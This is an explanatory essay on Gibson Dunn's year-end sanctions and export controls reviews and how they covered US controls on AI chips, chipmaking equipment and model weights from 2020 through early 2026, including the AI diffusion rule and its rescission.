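# Gibson Dunn's Year-End Sanctions and Export Controls Update and its coverage of AI chip controls

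## What is the review, and how do lawyers and compliance staff use it?

Every winter the law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher publishes a free, book-length review of the past year's changes in sanctions, export controls and related trade law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Sanctions forbid or limit dealings with particular people, companies or countries. Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Each edition of the review covers the year's changes to those rules.

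Each edition covers one calendar year and comes out early in the next. The most recent, Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), appeared on February 6, 2026, and has about 214,000 characters, or somewhat over 30,000 words. Four of its six chapters cover the United States (sanctions, export controls, foreign investment and imports), and the EU and the UK have one each. The previous edition, Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), appeared on February 6, 2025, and was longer, at about 234,000 characters. The firm labels every edition a "client alert", the name it also uses for its free bulletins on single legal developments.

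### Authors and history

The firm's international trade lawyers write the review. Gibson Dunn credits the edition for 2025 to 43 people, including specialists in London, Brussels, Munich and Hong Kong as well as the Washington group. Some of them used to work for the government. Adam M. Smith, a co-chair of the group, had been senior advisor to the director of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, and a director on the National Security Council under President Obama, according to a webcast notice from Gibson Dunn (2017). The firm calls many of its trade lawyers "principal architects of key sanctions and export controls regimes" on the page for its *International Comparative Legal Guide* chapters. Its examples there are UN sanctions and US measures against Iran, Russia, Cuba and Myanmar, none of which concern chips.

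The review, too, began with sanctions. It goes back at least to February 6, 2017, when Gibson Dunn (2017) covered the sanctions of 2016 and set out to "explain and clarify the law and the mechanisms by which it might change". A year later, Gibson Dunn (2018) called the next edition "a recap of the continuing evolution of sanctions". The edition for 2019 (Gibson Dunn, 2020) still opened with OFAC's blacklistings and penalties. It ran to about 131,000 characters, little more than half the length of the edition for 2024.

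Gibson Dunn added export controls to the review's title with its *2020 Year-End Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2021). By then the Commerce Department had placed more than 150 affiliates of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive specified items. In the firm's judgment, the Entity List had begun to rival the Treasury's main sanctions list as a tool of first resort against large economies. The *2021 Year-End Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2022), addressed "To Our Clients and Friends", kept the new title, as did the next two editions. The firm changed the title to "International Trade" with the edition for 2024, which also had a separate chapter on import restrictions, including tariffs.

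AI moved up the table of contents over the same years. In Gibson Dunn's *2022 Year-End Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2023) and *2023 Year-End Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2024), the chip rules appear under "Export Controls" in a chapter called "U.S. Trade Controls on China". The edition for 2024 has a general chapter on US export controls, with China as its first heading and "Artificial Intelligence" as the sixth item under China. In the edition for 2025, AI is the first heading of that chapter and China has no heading of its own. Much of the AI section still concerns China, so anyone comparing editions has to look under AI for material that earlier editions put under China.

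### How US export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Weapons fall under a separate State Department regime. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

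Consider a company that wants to sell a server full of AI chips to a customer abroad. Its compliance staff first have to settle whether the EAR apply at all. In the edition for 2020, Gibson Dunn sets out four grounds on which they can:

- the item is of US origin;
- it is foreign-made, but the exporter is shipping it from the United States;
- it is foreign-made and contains more than a minimal amount of controlled US content;
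- it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or of a plant (or a major component of a plant) that is itself such a product.

The third ground depends on how much controlled US content an item contains. For Russia, the EAR apply once that content exceeds 25 percent, according to Gibson Dunn's 2022 edition. The last ground, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for chips. A factory in Asia can need a US license to sell a chip with no American parts because it used American design software or American-derived machinery to make it.

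The staff then classify the item. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Entries beginning with 3B cover chipmaking and testing equipment, and those with D or E as the second character cover software and technology, respectively. BIS sorts chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000. Items that fall under the EAR but match no ECCN are labeled EAR99. Companies can usually export them without a license, except to embargoed destinations, to restricted recipients or for prohibited uses.

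Classification and destination determine whether the seller needs a license, BIS's permission for a particular export. Many chip rules single out Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and the rules often also name Macau. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant can expect a refusal unless it shows good reason for approval.

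A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if it meets stated conditions. Gibson Dunn describes one from 2024, Implemented Export Control, that covers certain items going to countries with controls similar to the American ones. Under the validated end user program, BIS instead approves a buyer in advance, and the buyer may then receive specified items without a separate license for each shipment. In October 2024 BIS opened the program to data centers in most countries outside Group D:5. Applicants must disclose their owners, current and potential customers, network design and security plans, and must agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A panel decides on applications, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. As of the 2024 edition, no data center had publicly received the status, and the firm thought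 the heavy paperwork was the likely reason.

Even an ordinary product may need a license, depending on who receives it. A seller needs a license to send an organization on the Entity List any item specified in its entry. BIS added about a hundred China-related entities in 2025, by Gibson Dunn's count. For most of the list's history, its restrictions didn't cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. OFAC's sanctions, by contrast, automatically cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties. What the seller knows also matters. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from willful blindness, so failing to ask who the final user is doesn't protect a seller.

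The legal status of a rule matters as much as its content. A proposed rule creates no duties. BIS proposed wider controls on military users in 2024, for example, and had still not adopted them when the edition for 2025 appeared. An interim final rule is binding from its effective date, which can be immediate or months away, although the agency may still take comments and revise it. BIS's rule of September 29, 2025, extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It took effect immediately, but BIS suspended it for a year that November. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, also an interim final rule, would have required licenses worldwide for advanced AI chips, but two days before it was due to take effect, the government announced that it was rescinding the rule.

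### The EU and UK chapters

The EU has a single regulation on dual-use exports, which applies directly in every member state. Its control list traditionally followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agree on controls by consensus. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine it has vetoed controls on emerging technologies. Several EU governments therefore acted alone. Gibson Dunn reports in the edition for 2023 that the Netherlands, after American lobbying, restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in June of that year. The edition for 2024 adds France, which imposed controls on semiconductors and quantum computing in February 2024, and Italy and Germany, whose national lists of July 2024 cover chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. The firm's main concern in these chapters is that a company can face different rules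 for the same product within one common market.

In the 2023 edition, Gibson Dunn thought EU-wide controls on advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology might follow in early 2024, but they took well over a year longer. According to the firm, the European Commission took the "unprecedented step" in 2025 of adding technologies to the EU control list that the multilateral lists do not cover, including advanced computing chips, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and quantum computers. The additions took effect in November 2025. The 2025 edition has only three paragraphs on EU export controls and gives no performance thresholds for the new chip entries, so an EU exporter would have to consult the EU list itself.

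Britain restricted chip exports to China before it had much written law on the subject. The 2023 edition notes that the government was rejecting most license applications to export semiconductor technology there, which the firm calls a "quiet approach". In 2024 the UK added semiconductor and quantum technologies to its controls, and in 2025 it moved these national entries into its main dual-use list, in line with the EU. The firm also reports that license refusals have exceeded 100 in every quarter since the third quarter of 2022, against a long-run average of 77, and that China accounts for most of them. Because those figures cover every kind of controlled item, and the firm attributes China's share mainly to controls on military end uses, they are weak evidence about chips in particular.

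The British chapter also discusses chips under investment screening. In July 2025 the High Court upheld an order that forced Chinese-backed investors to sell an 80.2 percent stake in a UK semiconductor business. Compliance staff can learn less from British enforcement than from American enforcement, because the British customs authority generally does not name the companies it penalizes.

### Readers and uses

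The best evidence of the review's intended audience is a sanctions webcast that Gibson Dunn held two days after the edition for 2016 came out. The firm recommended the webcast to in-house lawyers, compliance officers, directors, finance and audit staff, and managers responsible for overseas business, the same list it had used for a webcast the year before (Gibson Dunn, 2016). The notice for the 2017 webcast does not mention continuing-education credit, which many US lawyers must earn to keep their licenses.

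There is little evidence of how readers use the review. Annual reviews of this kind circulate beyond a firm's clients. For example, Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog carried one from a rival firm, *Paul Weiss Reviews Economic Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Developments for 2017* (2018). There is little documentation of legal databases republishing Gibson Dunn's review, or of law journals, policy papers or court filings citing it, so any claim about its influence would be a guess.

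Most passages in the review summarize a rule in a paragraph or a few bullet points and link to a longer source, which makes the review useful to a lawyer as a starting point. The passage on the Entity List ownership rule of September 2025, for example, gives the date, the 50 percent test and four main effects, and refers to an earlier client alert for the detail. A careful reader would go from the alert to the rule as BIS published it, and then to the current text of the EAR. Checking the current text is essential because the rule's suspension ran only until November 9, 2026, and an edition from February 2026 cannot cover what happened afterward. Some passages cite the regulations directly. In the edition for 2024, the account of the data center program cites the supplement (Part 748, Supplement No. 8) that lists what an applicant must disclose. The PDF of the edition for 2025 prints link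 addresses in full, such as those for the White House's trade policy memoranda, which helps anyone who keeps the document on file.

Under the heading "Attorney Advertising", each recent edition states that the material is for general information, reflects what was available at publication, and is not legal advice. The firm accepts no liability for its use, and reading it does not make anyone a client. The update also promotes the firm's services. Every edition ends with contact details for lawyers who sell advice on the rules it describes, and complicated, fast-changing rules bring them more work. Readers therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious when the firm stresses uncertainty or predicts tougher enforcement, although such predictions can also be right. This caution matters less for dates, thresholds and citations, which readers can check.

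Smaller firms publish reviews too. Torres and Diaz (2025), the managing member of Torres Trade Law and an intern there, covered the same year in *Export Controls & Sanctions* and identified volatility as its theme, much as Gibson Dunn stressed uncertainty. Their review came out on December 1, 2025, two months before Gibson Dunn's, which would have helped a compliance officer who wanted an overview before the year ended. On AI chips, the later date let Gibson Dunn include a chip-smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025 and the limited relief that BIS issued in January 2026 for sales of certain chips to China.

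## How did the editions for 2020 to 2024 explain the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment?

The edition for 2020 discusses chips mostly because of Huawei. The Commerce Department had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from most American products but not from foreign-made chips. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS complained that Huawei had responded by moving more of its supply chain outside the United States. Many of the foreign factories it used still depended on American equipment and software.

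BIS exploited that dependence in a rule of May 15, 2020, which applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in two ways. The EAR now covered any chip design that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced with specified US software or technology. They also covered any chip that another manufacturer made to Huawei's specifications, if the manufacturer's equipment was the direct product of specified US technology. For example, if a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) in Taiwan used such equipment, it now needed a BIS license to deliver a phone chip that Huawei had designed.

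Gibson Dunn called the rule "complicated" and concluded that BIS could now block many foreign-made chips for Huawei's phones and telecom equipment. The rule was narrow, though, because an unlisted Chinese company could still order a similar chip from the same foundry. BIS later used the same mechanism against China as a whole.

### The October 2022 rules

The edition for 2022 first describes letters in which BIS can privately tell a company, without issuing a rule, that it needs a license for particular items because of a risk of military use. Citing news reports, Gibson Dunn writes that in August 2022 BIS used this power to stop at least two US companies from sending certain AI chips to China and Russia. The firm doesn't name the companies, though they had already identified themselves publicly. At a BIS briefing that October, a questioner cited public statements by Nvidia and AMD that the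 letters covered the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X chips, and pointed out that companies building these chips into computers had received no letters. The official giving the briefing declined to comment on specific letters (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). A letter binds only the company that receives it, which is one reason to follow it with a general rule.

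In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It added Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) for advanced chips (3A090), computers containing them (4A090) and certain chipmaking equipment (3B090), and required licenses to send these items to China. Two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, extended the controls to foreign-made items. BIS also widened the existing rule for Huawei to restrict 28 other Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Gibson Dunn warned that the definition of "supercomputer" covered some data centers. According to Kendler, the threshold was 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) at 64 bits, within a specified physical volume.

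Other parts of the rule concerned Chinese chip factories. An exporter needed a license for any item under the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew the item would help make chips at a factory in China that produced any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16/14-nanometer generation or a more advanced one, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
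- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less.

The requirement also applied if the exporter knew the item was for chip production in China but didn't know whether the factory made such chips. These numerical thresholds match those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

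Gibson Dunn thought the limits on "U.S. persons" might be the most far-reaching of the controls. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as US companies. These people and companies now needed a license to ship items to an advanced Chinese chip factory, help ship them, or service them there, even if the items were wholly foreign. For example, an American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker could need a license to repair a Japanese machine in Shanghai. For equipment that matched the new 3B090 entry, the restriction applied regardless of what the factory made or what the U.S. person knew.

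The firm concluded that the rules "appear calculated to create an effective embargo" on supplying China with the means to make certain advanced chips and supercomputers, while Kendler said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly. "Embargo" is a fair description for advanced Chinese-owned factories, since applicants faced a presumption of denial. It fits less well for multinationals' factories in China, because BIS would consider their applications case by case. A temporary general license also let companies from the United States and some other countries keep using Chinese sites for limited work on goods bound elsewhere. The word was too strong for finished AI chips, because chips just below the thresholds remained legal to sell.

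The edition also wrongly dates BIS's announcement of the controls to October 13, 2022, the day they appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS's press release is dated October 7, and the equipment controls took effect that day. The limits on US persons followed on October 12 and the chip controls on October 21. A compliance officer who took October 13 as the starting point would therefore have missed two of the three effective dates. The same passage correctly describes a two-week rollout, and the firm's later work uses October 7.

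### Why the A800 escaped in 2022 but not in 2023

The 2022 chip control applied only to chips that met two thresholds, which Kendler gives as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this speed was the total over all inputs and outputs, in both directions, excluding links to volatile memory. Fast links matter because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results.

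BIS now expresses the computing test as TPP. The firm's client alert on the 2023 rules, Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2023), gives the full formula in a footnote:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already includes both operations, so the A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, without doubling it again. The 2022 computing threshold, on the same scale, was 300 × 16 = 4,800.

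The A100 had a TPP of 4,992, above that threshold, and its links reached 600 gigabytes per second, so the 2022 rule covered it. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but slower links. Those links were below the rule's speed threshold, so 3A090 did not cover the chip.

*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that BIS removed the speed test in October 2023. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control, so the controls now covered the A800 even though the chip had not changed. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only areas made with non-planar transistors. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the computing power of one restricted chip.

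Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported the thresholds in the 2023 rule:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

If a data center chip has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters, its density is about 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a with the most powerful chips. At 500 square millimeters the density is 4, and the chip falls under 3A090.b. At 800 square millimeters the density is 2.5, and 3A090 doesn't apply. A designer can therefore avoid the control by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive to produce.

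Gibson Dunn's account of this change is incomplete. The alert gives the formulas but not the thresholds. Both the alert and the passage in the 2023 edition describe the change as an extra density test, without mentioning that BIS had dropped the speed test. A client selling A800s would have had to read BIS's documents to learn that the feature that had kept the chip legal no longer mattered.

### More countries and more checking

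Two rules came out on October 17, 2023, one for chips and one for equipment. Gibson Dunn considered their wider geographic reach "perhaps the most significant development". The equipment rule extended controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. The chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), had a longer list. It added countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which raise concerns about national security and missile technology, apart from a few that also belong to groups of close partners. The edition for 2023 seems to have switched the lists, describing the chip rule as reaching the 21 embargoed countries and the equipment rule as reaching 44 more destinations. A seller relying on it might ship AI chips without a license to a country that is in Group D:4 but under no arms embargo. BIS's press release also described the chip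 rule confusingly, but the firm's alert of October 2023 had assigned both license requirements correctly.

BIS feared that chips would reach China through these countries. It planned to approve most sales to them, while keeping a presumption of denial for China and other embargoed destinations. It also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country or Macau. Without that requirement, a Chinese cloud company could have put the chips in a data center abroad and trained its models there. The firm's alert points out that Chinese developers could still lease computing power from someone else's data center. BIS acknowledged this gap and asked for comments on it.

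BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for some less powerful chips. A seller with a written purchase order notifies BIS before exporting to China, and within 25 days BIS decides whether the sale may go ahead under the exception or needs a license. The exception doesn't cover military buyers. Gibson Dunn thought NAC also had a second purpose, which was to let BIS learn from the notices who in China was seeking such chips and why.

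In this edition, Gibson Dunn warned mainly about due diligence, the checks a company makes on its customers and their plans. BIS had added five "red flags", or warning signs, to its guidance. One applies to a foundry when a customer from an embargoed country orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Another applies when a customer merely intends to make restricted chips. Gibson Dunn thought companies would find it hard to automate screening for such intentions and would need to spend more on compliance. In the alert, the firm added that some sellers would have to calculate performance density for thousands of products, often without the data or engineers to do it.

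Others shared the firm's view that the rules were a burden. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the advanced computing side of the 2022 rules and on the rules in general, and one commenter wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand them. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the wording of 3A090 and replaced some catch-all language with a list of ECCNs. The commenters were mostly companies and others with a stake in lighter rules, so their agreement with the firm supports its view but doesn't prove it.

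The alert also gives a more specific warning about American executives at foreign chip companies. Under US sanctions, an executive can often step aside from a deal that a US person may not join, and the company can keep the details from them. But BIS said that executives could be breaking the law if they try to avoid a license requirement by limiting the information they would normally receive. A policy written for sanctions could therefore get an executive into trouble under the chip rules.

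The US controls also depended on the Netherlands and Japan, which are home to some of the most important makers of chipmaking equipment. In the edition for 2022, Gibson Dunn took news reports of an agreement among the three governments as a sign that joint controls were "imminent". A year later, the firm described the Dutch and Japanese measures as "limited though still meaningful". That edition's chapter on China covers them in only part of a sentence and doesn't list the machines or effective dates, so a toolmaker would have to check the Dutch and Japanese rules to find out whether its products needed a license there.

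### From April 2024 to January 2025

The edition for 2024 covers three further rounds. In April 2024 BIS narrowed NAC to embargoed destinations, Macau and companies based there. Most other sales that had relied on NAC moved to a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorization, which requires no advance notice. The April rule also confirmed that a seller needs a license to export parts for China's own chipmaking machines. Gibson Dunn called the changes "significant alterations". Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) quotes a more modest description from BIS, that the rule "corrects inadvertent errors" and adds clarifications. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Rules* describes real changes to licensing policy and to the limits on US persons, but says the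 rule left some important questions unanswered, including how to tell where a company has its headquarters. The changes were arguably significant for companies that had used NAC, but the basic design of the controls stayed the same.

The rules that BIS released on December 2, 2024, went much further. They covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and software and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that supply an AI processor with data. BIS also added 140 organizations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Sixteen of the listed organizations received a "Footnote 5" label, which marks them as supporting China's production of advanced chips. US controls cover more foreign-made equipment when an organization with this label is involved.

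BIS also wrote new foreign direct product rules for this equipment. Earlier versions depended on how a foreign item was made, but the new ones also cover an item that merely contains a part made with US technology. Gibson Dunn recognized this as a novel expansion and explained its effect using Red Flag 26, one of eight new red flags. Because American tools are so common in chip production, BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with controlled US technology or software. Suppose a manufacturer outside the United States wants to sell an etching machine to a factory in China. If the machine matches one of the listed equipment entries and has a single chip in its control unit, BIS presumes that the rule covers it. The manufacturer must then rebut the presumption, qualify for an exception or get a license. Countries with equivalent controls are exempt, which gives governments a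 reason to adopt such controls.

The presumption addresses a problem the firm described in its 2023 alert. Foreign companies often couldn't find out how their equipment was made, so makers of similar products might reach different conclusions about whether US law applied. Under Red Flag 26, they all start from the presumption that it does, which favors BIS. The firm also predicted in 2023 that many companies might remove American equipment from their production lines to avoid the uncertainty, but by 2024 it had no figures to show whether they were doing so.

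On January 16, 2025, three days after the AI diffusion rule, BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It was aimed at foundries and at the companies that package and test finished chips. A customer might lie to a foundry about what a chip is for, and the foundry might have little reason to ask. The new rule therefore presumes that certain chips are powerful data center chips that need a license. Gibson Dunn lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

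- the designer is on a government list, which then had 33 names, or meets other conditions;
- one of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and attests that its transistor count is below a set limit;
- a foundry outside the embargoed countries and Macau packages the chip itself and verifies the count.

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on these chips, which would let the agency map the supply chain. The firm confusingly writes that the presumption applies to chips "meeting the parameters of ECCN 3A090.a". A chip that plainly met them would need no presumption, and counting its transistors would be pointless, so the presumption makes sense only for chips whose status is still in doubt. A smaller problem is that the edition first places the approved lists in Supplements 6 and 7 to Part 740 of the EAR, and a few lines later in Supplements 7 and 8.

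BIS published a correction to the license requirements in 3A090 eight days after the edition came out, so readers checking that entry from then on needed a newer text.

### How the forecasts did

Gibson Dunn predicted more controls in each edition, and through January 2025 the predictions were right. In early 2021 the firm expected President Biden to keep up the pressure on China. In the edition for 2022 it named quantum computing as a likely next target, and BIS restricted that technology in September 2024. In the edition for 2023 it thought "further refinements and possible future expansions" likely, and three rounds of chip rules followed within about a year.

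These predictions were fairly safe because the firm rarely gave dates or named the products that BIS would control next, and BIS was asking for comments on further restrictions. Forecasting was harder in the edition for 2024 because a new president had just taken office. Gibson Dunn called the Trump administration's priorities "opaque" but still expected frequent new rules that would "likely" expand the controls. In May 2025 the government announced that it was rescinding the AI diffusion rule, and in January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review for sales to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit more than four times the A100's TPP.

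## How did the review explain the AI diffusion rule and its rescission?

Before 2024, BIS controlled the hardware that AI developers need but not the models they build with it. Gibson Dunn's 2024 update describes two attempts to go beyond hardware controls: a reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025.

The proposed reporting rule would have required anyone who developed, acquired or possessed a "dual-use foundation model" or a large computing cluster to report to BIS every quarter, but it would not have restricted exports. Reports on clusters would have included their location and total computing power. Reports on models would have covered training, safety, reliability and cybersecurity, as well as who owned the weights and how the owners protected them. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers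 that training adjusts) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Gibson Dunn thought this wording significantly limited the number of models covered. BIS based the proposal on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked soon after taking office.

### What the diffusion rule controlled

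The Bureau of Industry and Security released the diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on January 13, 2025. Earlier rules had required licenses to send advanced AI chips to China, other embargoed countries and certain additional destinations. The new rule required a license to send them to any country, with exceptions that allowed most ordinary sales.

The rule also controlled AI models for the first time. A new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model is "closed" if its developer keeps the weights private. Foreign customers could still use these models over the internet, because the rule put no new controls on such access. BIS would start from a presumption of denial when reviewing license applications for the weights or for the large quantities of chips needed to train such models.

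Gibson Dunn explains the focus on weights by noting that developers need long, expensive training runs to produce them, but a thief can copy them like any other file. Models below the threshold were already widely available, which made them hard to control. The same reasoning fits the exemption for open models, since a license requirement cannot recall weights that anyone has been free to download. The firm also recognized that technical progress could soon make the threshold outdated.

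The control also applied to models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. The text of the rule, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treats a cluster of these chips as a "plant" and the weights as its product. If a company in Paris trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, it would have needed US permission or an exception to send the weights to Brazil. Fine-tuning the model would not have removed the control. Gibson Dunn mentions this foreign direct product rule but not Red Flag 28, the related warning to cloud companies. A cloud company helping a customer from outside the favored countries train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

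### The exceptions and the favored countries

The rule favored 18 destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. China, the other countries in Group D:5 and Macau remained largely closed. All other countries fell in between, and their buyers needed a license, an exception or a data center approval.

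Gibson Dunn describes three new license exceptions:

- Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) served companies with headquarters in the favored countries.
- Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips in order to develop, make or store such products, but not to train AI models.
- Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, counting purchases from all sellers.

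Gibson Dunn overstates the scope of AIA. It says the exception covers both chips and weights for qualifying companies anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau, but the rule's text in AGORA allows this only for weights. Chips could go only to companies located in a favored country, so a French company could have used AIA to send weights to its office in Brazil, but not chips for a data center there. Gibson Dunn also presents the rule's security measures as a general condition of AIA, while the text applies them to the storage of weights. Chip buyers had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the favored group.

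An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. The LPP limit therefore allowed about 1,700 H100s a year, enough for a university or a modest cloud business. Running continuously at their full rated 8-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would need about 340 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so a buyer with only one year's allowance could not have trained a model above the threshold within a year.

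BIS also extended Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), the license exception it had created in April 2024, to all countries outside Group D:5 and Macau. The exception covers less powerful chips and chips not meant for data centers. Without the change, the worldwide license requirement would have applied to gaming cards sold in friendly countries.

### Data center approvals

For larger projects, BIS divided the validated end user program for data centers, which it had opened only in October 2024, into two kinds of approval. "Universal" approval was for companies from the United States and the favored countries. It came with three limits on where a company could put its AI computing power:

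- no more than 25 percent outside the favored countries and the United States;
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 25,000 outside the favored group, but no more than 7,000 in any one country there. "National" approval was for companies from the remaining countries, except Macau and those in Group D:5, and had separate limits for each company and country.

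Gibson Dunn's update does not make clear whether the overall national cap was a total or an annual limit. It describes a "cumulative maximum installed base allocation" for every destination country and sets it at 790 million TPP "per year". That is about 50,000 H100s, which at full rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If the cap was a total, a country would have had to stop at 50,000 chips, but if it was annual, it would have allowed 150,000 after three years. "Cumulative" and "installed base" suggest a total, but a lawyer planning a data center would have had to check the regulation before relying on the firm's figure.

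### Objections and the case for the rule

Gibson Dunn reports "unprecedented complaints" from American hardware and software companies and close US allies, and says they feared the controls would slow their own AI work too much for them to compete with China. The update doesn't name the critics, but Nvidia was one, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which would have limited its sales in most of the world.

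The list of favored countries helps explain why allies objected. It included ten of the EU's 27 members but left out the rest, including Poland, a NATO ally. A company could therefore have faced different American limits in Warsaw and Berlin, despite the EU's single market. Gibson Dunn notes that the list also omitted some countries that had joined the United States in controlling exports to Russia.

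The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the rule on its guidance page as a way to create "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the aim was to keep the means of training advanced AI away from adversaries and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. A worldwide license requirement also addressed a weakness of country-by-country rules, which smugglers can avoid by shipping through a country where no license is needed. BIS later cited that risk to justify new controls on five countries, even as it rescinded the rule.

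### The rescission and the first forecast

In February 2025, Gibson Dunn said the two AI rules "could be subject to delay or reconsideration" because BIS had issued both partly under the executive order that Trump had revoked. The firm still thought any final rule would probably fit the new administration's aim of containing China.

The rule was later reconsidered, but mainly for other reasons. Jenner & Block reports that on May 13, 2025, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and a threat to American innovation. Gibson Dunn's update for 2025 adds that sorting countries into tiers could harm US relations with them. These are objections to the policy itself, and they would have applied even if the executive order had remained in force.

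The legal argument was also weaker for the diffusion rule than for the reporting proposal, because revoking Executive Order 14110 did not remove the main legal basis for the rule's controls. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the authority citations for the parts on foreign-made goods and license exceptions list the statute behind BIS's export controls and several older executive orders, but not Executive Order 14110.

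Gibson Dunn also calls May 15, 2025, the rule's "effective date", but the official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives January 13. Companies had to comply by May 15, though some security requirements for storing model weights had a compliance date in January 2026. The public could also comment until May 15, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, so BIS announced the rescission before the comment period ended. The rule had already changed the regulations by then, so a press release could not simply stop it from taking effect.

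### Eighteen months on the books

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Soon after the announcement, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had not published the notice needed to remove it. The 2025 edition reports the rescission and the lack of a replacement, but its AI section does not mention that the rule's text was still in the regulations. This omission was serious because a compliance officer reading the review in February 2026 could easily have concluded that the rule no longer existed.

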